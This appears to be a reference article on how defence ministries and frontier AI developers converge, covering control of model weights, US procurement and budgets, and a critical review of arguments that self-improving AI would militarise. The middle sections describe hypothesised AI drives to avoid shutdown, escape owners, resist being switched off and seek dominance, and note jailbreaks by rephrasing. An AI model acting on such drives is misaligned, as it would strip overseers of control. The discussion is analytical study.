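# How defence establishments merge with military AI programmes

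## What defence establishments and AI developers bring to each other

Convergence is the process by which a country's defence establishment and its AI developers come to share money, staff, infrastructure, rules and aims. Armed forces have used narrow AI for years, such as software that picks out vehicles in drone footage. They are now adopting general-purpose models, each of which can summarise a report, write a computer program and interpret a photograph. Private companies train most of these models, mainly for civilian customers, so a defence ministry that wants one usually has to negotiate with an organisation it neither created nor controls.

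### What a defence establishment has

A defence establishment consists of a country's armed forces, its defence ministry, its military intelligence agencies and the companies that regularly supply it with arms. The forces train and fight. The ministry sets policy, signs contracts and pays. The agencies collect and interpret information about other countries' forces, and the suppliers build and maintain equipment, often for decades. The US defence ministry, known as the Pentagon, is legally the Department of Defense. It has used "Department of War" as a secondary title since September 2025, but Congress had still not made that title official by late October 2026, according to Defence24's *Trouble at the US Department of War. Are Trump's plans falling apart?* (2026).

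A defence establishment's most visible asset is money. The US administration asked for about $1.45 trillion for the fiscal year ending in September 2027, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. Of this, $1.1 trillion would come through the ordinary yearly spending bills and $350 billion through reconciliation, a procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. Congress had settled neither part by 17 November 2026, the date of Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Much of any such sum goes to people and equipment already in service. The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft bill of November 2026, *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), sets aside some $56 billion for the pay, allowances and related costs of the active-duty Army alone. A ministry can therefore turn only part of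 the total towards AI at short notice, although one per cent of it would still be $14.5 billion.

Secret data are harder to price. *AI and International Security*, a paper from the AI company OpenAI (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), explains that US rules reserve the label "secret" for information whose release could cause "serious" damage to national security, and "top secret" for "exceptionally grave" damage. Satellite images, intercepted messages, weapon test results and war plans can all fall under these labels. Developers train their models largely on material from the internet, where such data should not appear. To work with such data, a company needs staff with security clearances, approved buildings and access to a classified network, which is a closed government network for secret data (Impact Levels 6 and 7 in the US government's cloud computing terms). The government decides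 who gets each of these.

States also have legal powers that companies lack. They can classify information, restrict exports and, in many countries, direct industry in an emergency. Above all, their armed forces may lawfully use force on government orders, within the law of armed conflict. A developer can sell a decision-support system, but only the state has the authority to act on what it proposes. Such systems are software that gathers data and proposes plans, targets or priorities for a human to approve.

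### How developers make and serve a model

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, that trains the most capable general-purpose models. Its central product is a neural network, a program made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. During training, software gives the network an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this over billions or trillions of examples. The resulting abilities exist only in the weights, because nobody writes them as instructions. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run and alter the model.

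The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, initiated by a group of governments and written by more than 100 independent experts, divides AI development into six stages. Developers first collect and clean the data. Pre-training then takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model with broad knowledge. In post-training, developers refine the base model by giving it worked examples from a particular field, or by letting it attempt tasks and rewarding the better outputs. This needs less computing than pre-training but a great deal of human labour. Post-training is also one way to turn a general model into a military-tuned one, meaning one with further training or different safeguards for military users.

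Post-training also produces refusals, in which a model declines a request, such as one for help in making a nerve agent. The developer rewards the model for declining such requests and penalises it for complying, until the tendency to refuse becomes part of the weights. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that users can still sometimes obtain harmful outputs by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps.

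In the fourth stage, developers combine the model with other software to make a usable system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, including GPT-5, with a chat window and web access. Many systems also include a filter, a separate program that checks the model's inputs and outputs. Whoever operates the system can loosen a filter by changing a setting, but has less direct control over the model's own refusals. Those depend on the model's weights, so removing them reliably takes further training or some other alteration of the model.

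The fifth stage is deployment. The developer may publish the weights for anyone to download (an open-weight model) or keep them closed and sell access. A closed model needs a host, which runs it on its own servers and answers customers' requests over a network. The host may be the developer or a cloud company that rents out computing. The last stage is updating. Developers correct faults and add recent knowledge through more fine-tuning or links to outside databases, without repeating pre-training. On a closed network, somebody has to bring in each new version.

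Experts estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A large defence ministry could pay that, but it lacks the skilled staff, the computing capacity, and an organisation that can repeat the work each time the current model falls behind. Little of the necessary knowledge is published, and outsiders, including policymakers, know only a limited amount about how most advanced models are developed. Distillation, in which a "student" model trains on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", is cheaper, and some researchers have managed it with as few as 1,000 examples. Because it requires a teacher, a ministry could use it to follow the frontier but not to advance it directly.

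Pruet and colleagues estimate that the United States has more than five million graphics processors dedicated to AI. They compare the Pentagon's 2025 budget for research, development and testing, about $140 billion, with US private investment in AI, which passed $100 billion in 2024, and with the biggest cloud companies' spending on AI infrastructure in 2025, which was several times larger. They conclude that private spending on advanced AI plausibly exceeds the military research budget of nearly every country. The comparison is rough, as they acknowledge, because public accounts do not usually separate the development of AI from the running of commercial services. OpenAI also has an interest in how large the private contribution looks. Still, the gap between private AI spending and most countries' defence research budgets is wide enough that the conclusion would hold even if the figures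 were considerably wrong.

However, owning chips does not guarantee being able to direct their use. Pruet and colleagues propose measuring this ability by "compute mobilization latency", the time between a government's decision to use computing for a national purpose and the capacity being ready. A country could have more chips than any rival and still have a high latency if the chips sit in many companies' data centres and serve other customers.

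### Four degrees of convergence

"Convergence" covers both an armed force that rents a chatbot and one that trains its own frontier model, so the term is more useful when divided into four degrees: purchase, dependence, direction of development and merger.

In a purchase, a ministry buys a product that the developer would make anyway and that the ministry could replace without much trouble. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for everyday AI tools, is an example. More than 1.3 million personnel used it in its first five months, according to the Department of War's *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies*. That figure measures how widely the platform is used, but not how badly the work would suffer if one of the models behind it disappeared.

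A ministry becomes dependent on a supplier when it can no longer replace that supplier without serious delay or loss. In a court complaint of March 2026, Anthropic wrote that its model Claude was "reportedly" the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified systems. The company had reason to stress its own importance, and being the sole supplier does not by itself prove dependence, because that also depends on how much work runs through the model. But with only one supplier, the Pentagon would lack the quickest remedy, which is to switch to a rival already on the network. The Pentagon says it aims to prevent such lock-in, and it has since made agreements with eight companies for its classified networks. Dependence can develop without anyone deciding on it, as staff gradually rearrange their work around a tool.

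Military needs can start to shape what a developer builds. Anthropic says it has developed Claude models that help the Pentagon protect national security. Influence can also run the other way, when a ministry redesigns its procedures to suit what the available models do well.

A merger occurs when one organisation, under one chain of command, both trains the models and puts them to military use. An example would be a defence ministry laboratory that employed the researchers, owned the data centres and trained its own frontier model. MeriTalk reports that the US budget request includes $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, which such a laboratory would need. The infrastructure alone would not amount to a merger, because the government could also use it to run models that companies had trained.

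### Four questions of control

Knowing the degree of convergence does not tell an observer who controls a given system. Four more specific questions do that better.

- Who holds the weights?
- Who runs the system from day to day?
- Who sets the rules of use?
- Who can stop or withdraw it?

Suppose a ministry's logistics staff use an AI assistant to draft supply plans. A developer trained the underlying model, a cloud company hosts it, and a contractor built and maintains the assistant. The developer has a usage policy that sets rules for what customers may do with its models, and the contracts extend that policy to the other parties.

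| Question | Party | What puts it in that position |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the weights? | The cloud company | It keeps the working copy on servers that the developer cannot enter |
| Who runs the system from day to day? | The contractor | It connects the data, manages accounts and repairs faults |
| Who sets the rules of use? | The developer | Its usage policy binds the other three by contract |
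| Who can stop or withdraw it? | The ministry | It can order its staff off the system and end the contract |

The first row follows a real arrangement. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, rents out other companies' models through a service called Bedrock. AWS's *Data protection*, part of the Bedrock documentation, explains that after a developer delivers its model, Bedrock copies the developer's software into accounts that an Amazon team owns and operates. The developer cannot access those accounts, so it cannot see the logs, customers' requests or the model's answers. Microsoft describes a similar separation for the OpenAI models it hosts. These run in Microsoft's cloud and do not interact with OpenAI's services, and OpenAI has no access to customers' requests.

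A developer in this position can write rules but cannot see whether anyone breaks them, so the host has to enforce them. Microsoft filters requests and answers, looks for patterns that suggest a breach of its code of conduct, may have its employees review samples, and can slow or suspend a customer's access. The host in the invented case would therefore probably share control over the rules and the power to stop the system with the parties in the table. Some customers may apply for modified monitoring, which removes human review. In the cloud for US government bodies, the content filter was on by default as of February 2025, and customers who needed a different one could request it through a form, according to Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service and features in Azure Government*. Most of this describes standard commercial services, and a contract for a classified network can set other terms.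 The developer's only rules that apply without anyone enforcing them are the refusals trained into the model's weights.

When a customer trains one of these models further on its own data, Microsoft reserves the adapted version for that customer, who may also delete it. The adapted model still runs in Microsoft's cloud, so a ministry could have exclusive use of a military-tuned model without holding the weights it would need to run it elsewhere.

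The power to stop a running service is also separate from the power to withdraw the model so that the user cannot start it again. During a dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic told a US appeals court in April 2026 that it has no visibility into its models, no technical ability to control them and no "kill switch" once the Pentagon has deployed them, as Axios reported in *Anthropic* (2026). The statement served the company's case, but it is consistent with how AWS describes its hosting. According to the same filing, the Pentagon can test a model before deploying it. A developer without a kill switch still has some influence over future use, because it can decline to supply the next version, and the old one will slowly lose its value. If a model's weights are open, the developer cannot even withdraw it, because it cannot recall copies that others have already downloaded.

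The answers to the four questions therefore do not always follow from the degree of convergence. A ministry that downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own machines holds the weights, operates the system, can retrain the model to change what it refuses and can switch everything off, although its relationship with the developer has barely reached the purchase stage. A ministry that depends on a closed model in another organisation's data centre may have far closer ties to its supplier but much less control.

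## The argument that armed forces and AI projects will merge

Turchin and Denkenberger, in their 2018 book chapter *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, argue that a merger between armed forces and AI projects is almost inevitable once an AI can improve its own design. They suppose that repeated improvements could make the AI a superintelligence, exceeding human ability in nearly every field. It would acquire military aims whatever its makers had intended. Armed forces would meanwhile hand more and more of their own work to AI, until the two processes met in one system. That system would have "quicker takeoff speeds, but a distorted value system", meaning that it would gain ability faster than its rivals but pursue the wrong ends.

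Turchin and Denkenberger define militarisation broadly, as the creation of instruments that can kill an opponent or "change his will without negotiations", together with the strategies for winning a contest for world power. Hacking a rival laboratory or manipulating public opinion on a large scale would count. An AI could therefore militarise in this sense without involving an army, which makes the chapter's conclusion easier to reach than it first appears.

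### From an AI's goals to a military project

The argument starts from Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), which held that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would share certain "drives", meaning tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". For example, a program built to win at chess will win more games if it has more computing power and nobody switches it off, so acquiring computers and avoiding shutdown would help it win, even though neither is part of its goal.

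Turchin and Denkenberger add power over rivals to the list. If an AI's goals cover the whole Earth, or have no limit in space and time, they will conflict with what other people and systems are trying to do. The AI can then be sure of reaching its goals only if it can defeat the others. A well-meaning AI would need this power too, because to protect everybody from dangerous AI it would have to be able to reach everybody and stop every other project.

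The AI's possible opponents include nation states, other research teams, other AIs and its own owners, who might switch it off. How soon another AI appears depends on how close the race is. Turchin and Denkenberger estimate that if 1,000 teams succeeded at random moments within a year, the second AI would follow the first after about eight hours. They concede that most teams at the time were working on narrow AI, so the real gap would probably be longer.

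The argument first connects to armed force when it compares two ways an AI could become superintelligent. The AI might escape from its owners and improve itself alone, or its owners might help it at every stage. An AI in hiding has to be small, mobile and alert to its surroundings, while an AI rebuilding itself needs a larger program and long periods of attention to its own workings. The escaped AI has to do both at once, and it has made enemies of the people best placed to stop it. An AI that cooperates does not have to hide, and its owners can restart it if it crashes halfway through an upgrade. Turchin and Denkenberger conclude that a team whose AI cooperates fully will advance faster than a team whose AI is trying to escape.

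According to the chapter, the owners who would most help an AI gain power are those who want it "for getting dominance over the outside world", and they would most likely be military or close to the military. A laboratory that wanted its AI to prove theorems would have less reason to help it gain power beyond the laboratory. The race would therefore favour military projects. A government might also seize civilian research once its military value became clear, as Turchin and Denkenberger say happened at the start of the Manhattan Project, the US programme that built the atomic bomb.

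They give the armed forces' side of the argument only two paragraphs. They write that armies have already accepted AI in drones and that, as the software improves, it will take on strategic planning, complex logistics, targeting, communication and dealings with political planners. Their evidence comes largely from *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Defense* (De Spiegeleire, Maas and Sweijs, 2017), a report that the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies published with money from the Dutch defence ministry.

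The claim about distorted values starts from the smaller goals that any large goal produces, which call for particular abilities. A system can easily reuse an ability it already has, so its abilities influence which methods it chooses. An AI built up for war would be better at violence than at negotiation, and would tend to choose violence even where talks might work. It might also postpone its original purpose indefinitely, because another enemy could always appear. Turchin and Denkenberger compare this with the Soviet Union, which spent heavily on its armed forces at the expense of the workers whose welfare was its declared aim. The comparison makes the mechanism plausible, but it concerns a human institution. Researchers can test directly whether further training distorts a model's values.

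According to the chapter, the people who start such a project are a second source of distortion. Anyone willing to launch a powerful and poorly understood system is likely to have an unusual appetite for risk and power, so even an AI that served its creators faithfully would probably serve unusual aims.

### Lem's forecast of 1959

Part of this reasoning is much older than research on AI drives. Turchin and Denkenberger translate a passage from *Investigation*, a 1959 novel by the Polish writer Stanisław Lem, in which a character predicts how the nuclear arms race will develop. He says that once both sides have reached the limit of what weapons can do, only the "command staff's brain" will remain to be improved. Since nobody can improve a human brain, each side will build a strategic computer. He compares these computers to chess players and says that one that sees ten moves ahead always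 beats one that sees eight or nine.

To plan well, the computer needs more and more data about society, and its recommendations affect more of civilian life. It may recommend that the country make more of a certain kind of steel and take out loans to pay for it. If parliament stops to debate the loans, the other side's machine can gain the lead, so parliament eventually loses its say. When the race speeds up, the machine first recommends that it be enlarged. The character expects the Earth to become a chessboard for two mechanical players, and concludes that nuclear war would be less destructive than their game.

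Parliament loses control here because debate takes time. This pressure would be just as strong if the computer had no aims of its own and only gave advice that was fast and usually right. Only the demand for enlargement resembles the drive towards self-improvement that Omohundro described almost fifty years later.

Turchin and Denkenberger acknowledge that private companies drove the AI race of their own time more than governments did, contrary to what Lem's character predicted. They suggest this happened because the decline of planned economies removed one use for a central machine, long periods of low interest in AI had made the technology look unpromising, and democracies have not been eager to replace their governments with an electronic brain.

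### How much faster would military backing have to be?

That concession makes the chapter's argument harder to sustain, because the argument depends on military projects overtaking the companies. The chapter mentions that large secret programmes might exist and that outsiders might not learn of them for years, but this is only a possibility. Its better reply is that armed forces, though they have rarely paid for basic science, took up nuclear, rocket and computer technology in the 1940s and advanced each rapidly with generous funding and concentrated effort.

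The premise about cooperation does not favour military projects either, because a company whose AI works willingly with its staff has the same advantage over a rival with a rebellious AI as a military laboratory would have. *Instrumental succession*, a 2026 article, makes the related argument that competition gives an AI and its controllers strong reasons to keep acquiring resources and improving capabilities together, but the competitors it describes are AI companies in several countries. The race would select military projects only if military backing itself made a project faster.

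The following example, invented for this reference and not based on any real race, relates the speed of military-backed projects to their chance of winning. Suppose that ten equally placed projects are trying to build the first superintelligence and that two of them have military backing. Each project's finishing time is independent of the others and follows an exponential distribution, so its chance of finishing tomorrow is the same however long it has been running. An ordinary project works at speed 1 and a backed project at speed *k*. The chance that a group of projects contains the winner is then the group's combined speed divided by the combined speed of all ten. For the two backed projects, this is 2*k* / (2*k* + 8).

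| Speed of a backed project (*k*) | Chance that a backed project finishes first |
|---|---|
| 0.5 (half the ordinary speed) | 11% |
| 1 (no difference) | 20% |
| 3 | 43% |
| 10 | 71% |

If backing makes no difference, the two projects win 20 per cent of the time, which is their share of the field. They are more likely than not to win only if *k* is above 4. The selection argument therefore depends on the value of *k*, which Turchin and Denkenberger do not estimate.

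*k* might be high because a defence ministry can offer money, secret data and, in an emergency, first claim on scarce chips. Money alone is unlikely to raise it far, given the scale of private spending on advanced AI. But secrecy keeps out researchers who lack a clearance and makes it harder for those inside to exchange results with colleagues elsewhere. Approval and purchasing rules also cause delays, and there are well-developed theories of why armed forces adopt new technology slowly. Either secrecy or delay could push *k* below 1.

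The model leaves out the fact that real projects build on their earlier work, so a company with a long lead could beat a military project that was improving several times as fast. It also omits leaks and spying, which would bring the finishing times closer together, as they did when the physicist Klaus Fuchs passed nuclear secrets to the Soviet Union. The result also depends on what counts as backing. If eight of the ten projects had military contracts, and any contract counted as backing, a backed project would win 80 per cent of the time even at *k* = 1. That figure would come from a loose definition, because a developer that sells a ministry access to a chatbot has not become a military project.

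Seizure changes the result much more. Suppose that backing halves a project's speed, but the government takes over half of the civilian projects that finish first. The military then ends up with the winning AI 56 per cent of the time, 11 per cent by winning the race and about 44 per cent by taking over the winner. A state with this option does not need a fast project of its own, but it must notice in time that a civilian project is about to succeed, and take it over without driving away the people who make it work. The state may not notice in time. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University Press, describes how strategists and military experts could, until recently, laugh as AI futurists were shown the door.

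### What remains without a self-improving AI

The claim that defence organisations will hand their work to AI does not depend on the claim about an AI's own drives. It requires only that software does the work well enough and that the organisation wants to cut costs or fears a faster opponent. A ministry might automate its supply planning simply to save money. Even if an AI had every drive on Omohundro's list, it might never plan a campaign because the general staff refused to let it.

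The two claims also need different evidence. Contracts, staffing figures and records of who uses which system can show whether a defence organisation is changing. Showing that an AI has a drive to militarise would require evidence that it had far-reaching goals, could improve itself, and treated rivals as obstacles. The first kind of evidence is much easier to collect, but no amount of it would show that an AI had such a drive.

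The Hague Centre report supports the organisational claim less strongly than the chapter suggests. Turchin and Denkenberger say the report "showed" national defence evolving towards superintelligent AI. De Spiegeleire and colleagues call their report a "think-piece" and describe themselves as neither AI specialists nor military professionals. They sort AI into three kinds (narrow, general and superintelligent) and defence into four layers: the fighting forces, the ministry and its support bodies, the rest of the government's security work, and a wider network that includes companies and citizens. They use these categories to produce a table of options for small and medium-sized countries. For superintelligence, they mostly advise starting to talk to other people about it and rethinking what defence means.

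The report is more definite about the near term. It forecasts that learning software will "spill over from the civilian sector" and take over much of what civil servants do in defence ministries, including personnel, procurement, inventory and increasingly policy analysis. It also forecasts that military applications will borrow from civilian technology and "perhaps even merge" with it. This is also a forecast, but it does describe defence organisations moving towards AI. It counts against the selection argument, because armed forces that depend on spillover are following civilian developers. De Spiegeleire and colleagues wrote in 2017 that AI was developing far more dynamically outside defence research than inside it.

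Some of the dangers in the chapter do not require superintelligence. Turchin and Denkenberger list five functions that an advanced military AI would probably have: strategic planning, direct control of forces, nuclear warning and retaliation, the design and manufacture of weapons, and cyberattack. They argue that any of these could fail catastrophically even if the AI did not improve itself. An early-warning system might raise a false alarm that its operators find hard to recognise as a mistake. Two opposing systems might coexist peacefully for years and then attack each other within minutes, much as automated trading contributed to the stock market "flash crash" of 2010.

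MINT Lab's research review *AI in War and by the Military* reports a similar, later argument about cyber operations by Dubber and Lazar (2025). They say the most urgent military threat from AI comes from agents that plan and carry out whole cyber operations by themselves. Unlike a tank or a missile, such an agent could copy itself and spread its work over many computers. Its operators would have trouble recalling it even if it had no goals beyond its orders.

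### Objections and replies

The chapter assumes that an AI able to improve itself would do so. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, thinks this is less likely than most writers do. People have reason to fear an AI more capable than themselves, because it might not share their aims and they might be unable to stop it. An AI would have much the same reason to fear a more capable successor. If Salib is right, the AI might decline to build the system that is supposed to win the race.

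Turchin and Denkenberger had already noticed this difficulty. They write that a "parent" AI testing an improved copy of itself must be able to switch the copy off if the test fails, but the copy may be clever enough to resist. They expect the parent to develop a theory of AI safety for its own use, whereas Salib treats the danger as a reason not to start. Competition somewhat strengthens their answer, because an AI that waits for a safe method may lose to one that does not. Salib's objection is also weaker where human owners make the improvements, which Turchin and Denkenberger consider more probable. The owners could proceed without the AI's consent, but they could no longer count on its full cooperation, and the chapter's claim of greater speed depends on that cooperation.

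Another objection comes from Omohundro's own qualification. If drives appear only when nobody counteracts them, developers could try to build systems with limited goals that do not generate new ones. Turchin and Denkenberger list this among their peaceful alternatives, along with a global ban on such AI, an internationally controlled "AI nanny" that would prevent dangerous systems from appearing, and a world with so many AIs that none can dominate. They regard limited goals as a local solution, since a rival could gain an advantage by ignoring the limit. This worry is reasonable, but it assumes that a system without limits is more useful. A general may well prefer a planning system that reliably stays within its orders to a cleverer one that does not.

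Much of the earlier literature set militarisation aside for a different reason, assuming that the first superintelligence would be so far ahead of everyone else that it could prevail with little force and would need no arsenal. The chapter replies that an AI would not become superintelligent all at once. In its early stages it might have to compete with states and other AIs of similar strength, and it might choose crude methods if it were in a hurry. The slower the improvement, the longer this period lasts and the more an army could contribute. Slow improvement therefore strengthens the argument for merger, although it also gives governments more time to agree on an alternative.

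Carayannis and Draper (2022) take up that possibility in *Optimising peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty*. They accept much of the earlier analysis and reuse its definition of militarisation, but they consider advanced AI to be mainly a political problem. In their account, a state might use a superintelligence to wage war for world domination, or the superintelligence might wage such a war for itself. They also explain the distortion of values differently. Programmers may try to give a system principles that all humanity could accept, but politicians will want principles that suit their own country or ideology. Hasty changes could give the system contradictory goals and make it distrust the people who maintain it. A merged project would be especially vulnerable to this because politicians would already command it.

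Carayannis and Draper propose a treaty under which states would agree not to declare or engage in war with one another. It would take effect once 40 members of the United Nations had ratified it. A companion convention would forbid the development or possession of superintelligence as a weapon. As evidence that states might join, they draw on archival research showing that Britain and the United States accepted the Geneva Conventions of 1949 partly from self-interest and partly from concern for their standing among other states. They also hope that a superintelligence would take the treaty as a sign that humanity wants peace.

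The Geneva Conventions are a weak precedent here because they regulate how states treat people in war and do not require any state to give up a weapon that might decide one. Forty ratifications could also come entirely from countries with no advanced AI project. Turchin and Denkenberger point out that experts foresaw the dangers of a nuclear arms race in the 1940s, and that the race went ahead anyway. As evidence against the merger argument, a 2017 study by Seth Baum, cited by Carayannis and Draper, found little sign of military projects to build general AI. The study is old and could not have covered well-hidden programmes, but it shows that the merger had not visibly begun when Turchin and Denkenberger were writing.

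In their 2023 chapter *The challenge of advanced cyberwar and the place of cyberpeace*, Carayannis and Draper call political interference with a superintelligence "likely inevitable". They expect a Chinese system to follow very different principles from an American or Russian one, which could lead one state to attack a rival before the rival's system is finished. Turchin and Denkenberger likewise warn that a country falling behind might strike first at AI facilities, chip factories or scientists. The risk of such an attack would give a government a strong reason to put a leading civilian project under military protection. It would also give the project's leaders a reason to hide any military connection, since an openly military project would be a more obvious target.

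## Procurement: how money and contracts bring AI into the armed forces

Military backing can speed up an AI project only if the money arrives in time to be useful. The US purchasing system developed around ships, aircraft and missiles, which take years to design and then change slowly, whereas an AI model can fall behind its rivals within months. Since 2025 the Pentagon has tried to adapt through looser contracts, new purchasing rules and a very large budget request, which Congress had not approved by early December 2026.

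### One purchase from start to finish

This example is invented but follows the usual US calendar. In January 2026 an Army logistics command decides it wants an AI assistant to draft supply plans. It must first write a requirement stating what it cannot do now and how well the new product must do it. Officials can specify a missile's range and weight years before it is built, but they cannot know what the best AI model will be able to do in two years. A detailed requirement would therefore probably describe an outdated product by the time the assistant arrived.

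The command's funding request then competes with others inside the Army and the Pentagon before the president sends Congress a combined budget for the fiscal year that begins on 1 October. Each year, the armed services committees write a policy act that authorises programmes, and the appropriations committees write a separate act that funds them. By January 2026 the Pentagon was already finishing its request for fiscal 2027, so the command aims for fiscal 2028, whose money becomes available in October 2027 at the earliest, 21 months later. A developer that updated its model every month would release 21 versions during that wait.

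Congress can lengthen the wait by passing the spending act late. The government then runs on a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that extends the previous year's funding and generally prevents the armed forces from starting new programmes. Fiscal 2025 was the first time the US military operated under such a law for the entire year, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. Congress also grants money for research, purchase and upkeep under separate headings and restricts transfers between them. These headings suit a truck, which is designed, built and repaired in separate stages, but a model update may fix a fault, add a feature and replace the old product at once, so officials have to decide which heading to fund it from.

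The command's lawyers and buyers also have to choose a form of contract. Ordinary contracts follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which governs how officials compare bids and which standard clauses they must include. An other transaction agreement is a defence contract outside most of these rules, used mainly for prototypes. The two sides negotiate most of the terms, including the rights to any new software, and can change the work as they learn what the product does well. But the government gives up some protection, because many of the usual accounting and audit clauses apply only if its negotiators write them in.

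Rather than wait 21 months, the command uses unspent research money to sign an other transaction agreement for a prototype, which a few hundred planners test for a year. If the prototype succeeds, the law generally allows the Army to give the same company a production agreement without a new competition, provided that companies competed for the first one. This permission does not include funding. To last, the assistant has to become a programme of record, which has its own continuing line in the defence budget. An official is then responsible for requesting its funds every year, training its users and buying its updates.

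### The valley of death

Defence officials and companies use the term "valley of death" for the period after a successful prototype when research money has run out and programme money has not started. If the command's test runs from June 2026 to June 2027, it will end after the president has sent Congress a fiscal 2028 request that does not mention the assistant. The next chance is fiscal 2029, whose money arrives in October 2028. For 16 months, nobody has funds for a product that everyone involved agrees is useful. A large company can afford to wait, but a start-up with few other customers may have to lay off the staff who built it. The Army could move money from another programme, but that programme's managers will object, and larger transfers need the consent of congressional committees.

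The delay also undermines the test for AI. A missile that worked in June 2027 will work in much the same way in October 2028, but the AI model the planners began testing in June 2026 will by then be at least 28 months old. The Army will have to choose between fielding an outdated product and a newer one its planners have never tried.

The Pentagon's Replicator initiative shows how a well-publicised effort can stall. The Pentagon announced it in 2023 to field large numbers of cheap drones against China. An opinion article in Defense One (2026) describes it as "limping along" by 2025, with critics in Congress, no permanent home in the department and no consistent funding. The Pentagon dissolved it in late 2025 and gave its work to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG).

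### The awards of July 2025

On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's central AI office announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. Albon (2025) reports in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* that the companies were to develop "agentic" workflows, in which software carries out a series of steps instead of answering one question. Anthropic described its award as a two-year prototype other transaction agreement.

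The Pentagon did not specify which missions the work would support, though it had earlier named intelligence analysis, campaigning, logistics and data collection as areas of interest. At least in public, the department chose the suppliers before stating a detailed requirement, which reverses the usual order. This is a sensible way to buy a general-purpose model, because its best uses become clear only when people try it. It also gives the developers, who know the product best, more influence over what the department decides it needs.

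The $200 million is a ceiling, so the government can spend much less. Press reports often fail to distinguish between a contract's ceiling and the amount spent. The newsletter Banner and Backbone pointed out that in 2026 one outlet described an award to the radar maker Echodyne as a contract with a $250 million ceiling, while another called it a $250 million contract. The newsletter could not find the award in the official federal contract record, which can lag behind a signing. Adding up announced contracts will therefore tend to overstate how much the armed forces have paid for AI.

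### Buying on the developers' calendar

In the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the central AI office to arrange deliveries so that the newest models could be in use within 30 days of their public release. He made this "a primary procurement criterion" for models. The 30-day limit is far shorter than the 21-month wait in the logistics example, and the department can meet it only if it buys a continuing service in which the supplier can replace the model.

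The rule lets developers set the pace, because the 30 days start when a company releases a model to the public. Offering a model only to selected customers does not trigger the deadline. The rule also favours suppliers that already have cleared staff and a place on the department's networks, since a newcomer would struggle to obtain both in a month. Testing is the hardest part, because each new model may make different mistakes from the last, so earlier test results only partly apply. Hegseth openly accepted this risk, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", alignment being the degree to which a system does what its makers and users intend. That judgement may be fair for a tool that drafts supply plans, where a planner can catch an error, but it is much harder to defend for a system that proposes targets, which the strategy holds to the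 same deadline.

Several other rules in the strategy are meant to remove delays or strengthen the buyer's position. A Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, can waive any requirement not set by statute. Whether an AI system keeps its funding will depend largely on measures of how much staff use it and how much it helps them. Programme managers must insist on modular designs, with enough documentation for an outside company to connect or replace a part without help from the main contractor. Hegseth also ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into contracts for AI services.

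The modular rule is the most likely to preserve the department's control. If a planning system connects to its model through a documented interface, the department can replace one company's model with another's and keep the rest of the system, although staff may still rely on the model they know. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, a law firm's advice to contractors, warns that the rule will increase the pressure on suppliers to reveal how their products connect, and suggests that they decide in advance which designs and trade secrets to protect.

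A separate memorandum of the same date addresses the valley of death. From the fiscal 2028 budget, each portfolio acquisition executive, an official in charge of a group of related programmes, must set aside money for software upgrades, replacement modules and similar improvements. According to Holland & Knight, this money is called the "Innovation Insertion Increment". It would let the Army pay for the logistics assistant in 2027 without having named the product in a budget two years earlier. Fiscal 2028 begins in October 2027, so the reform involves the same 21-month wait as the command's original request.

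### The sums requested

The Pentagon's fiscal 2026 request was the first to include a separate line for autonomy and AI, at $13.4 billion. That was about 1.4 per cent of the $961.6 billion total in the Department of Defense's *Fiscal Year 2026 Mandatory Funding Overview* (2025). The line covered pilotless aircraft, autonomous land, surface and underwater vehicles, and supporting software. MeriTalk reported that only $200 million was specifically for AI and automation, with another $150 million to modernise old business systems. The four awards of July 2025 have a combined ceiling of $800 million, four times the amount specifically for AI and automation, so the companies could not all have reached their ceilings in fiscal 2026 unless the Pentagon drew on other accounts.

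The administration requested $54.6 billion for DAWG for fiscal 2027, up from $225.9 million the year before, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). Part of this increase, about 240-fold on paper, comes from bookkeeping. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request brings together all the department's unmanned efforts, including training and upkeep, under coordinated oversight for the first time. The official put the total at $53.6 billion, which ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production* divides as follows.

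| Purpose | Billions of dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Buying unmanned systems | 16.9 | 32% |
| Defence against drones | 14.4 | 27% |
| Supplying forces under attack | 13.5 | 25% |
| Collaborative autonomy (machines that work together) | 4.5 | 8% |
| Institutions and personnel | 4.3 | 8% |

Most of the money would buy equipment and supplies. The request's $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure includes more funding for general-purpose AI. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) lists both sums under next-generation technology and autonomy, which totals $102.5 billion. Hindustan Times' *Trump seeks $1.5 trillion defence budget for 2027* gives another figure, $58.5 billion for AI and battlefield command networks together. The categories probably overlap, so adding the figures would count some of the money twice.

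### What Congress has done with the request

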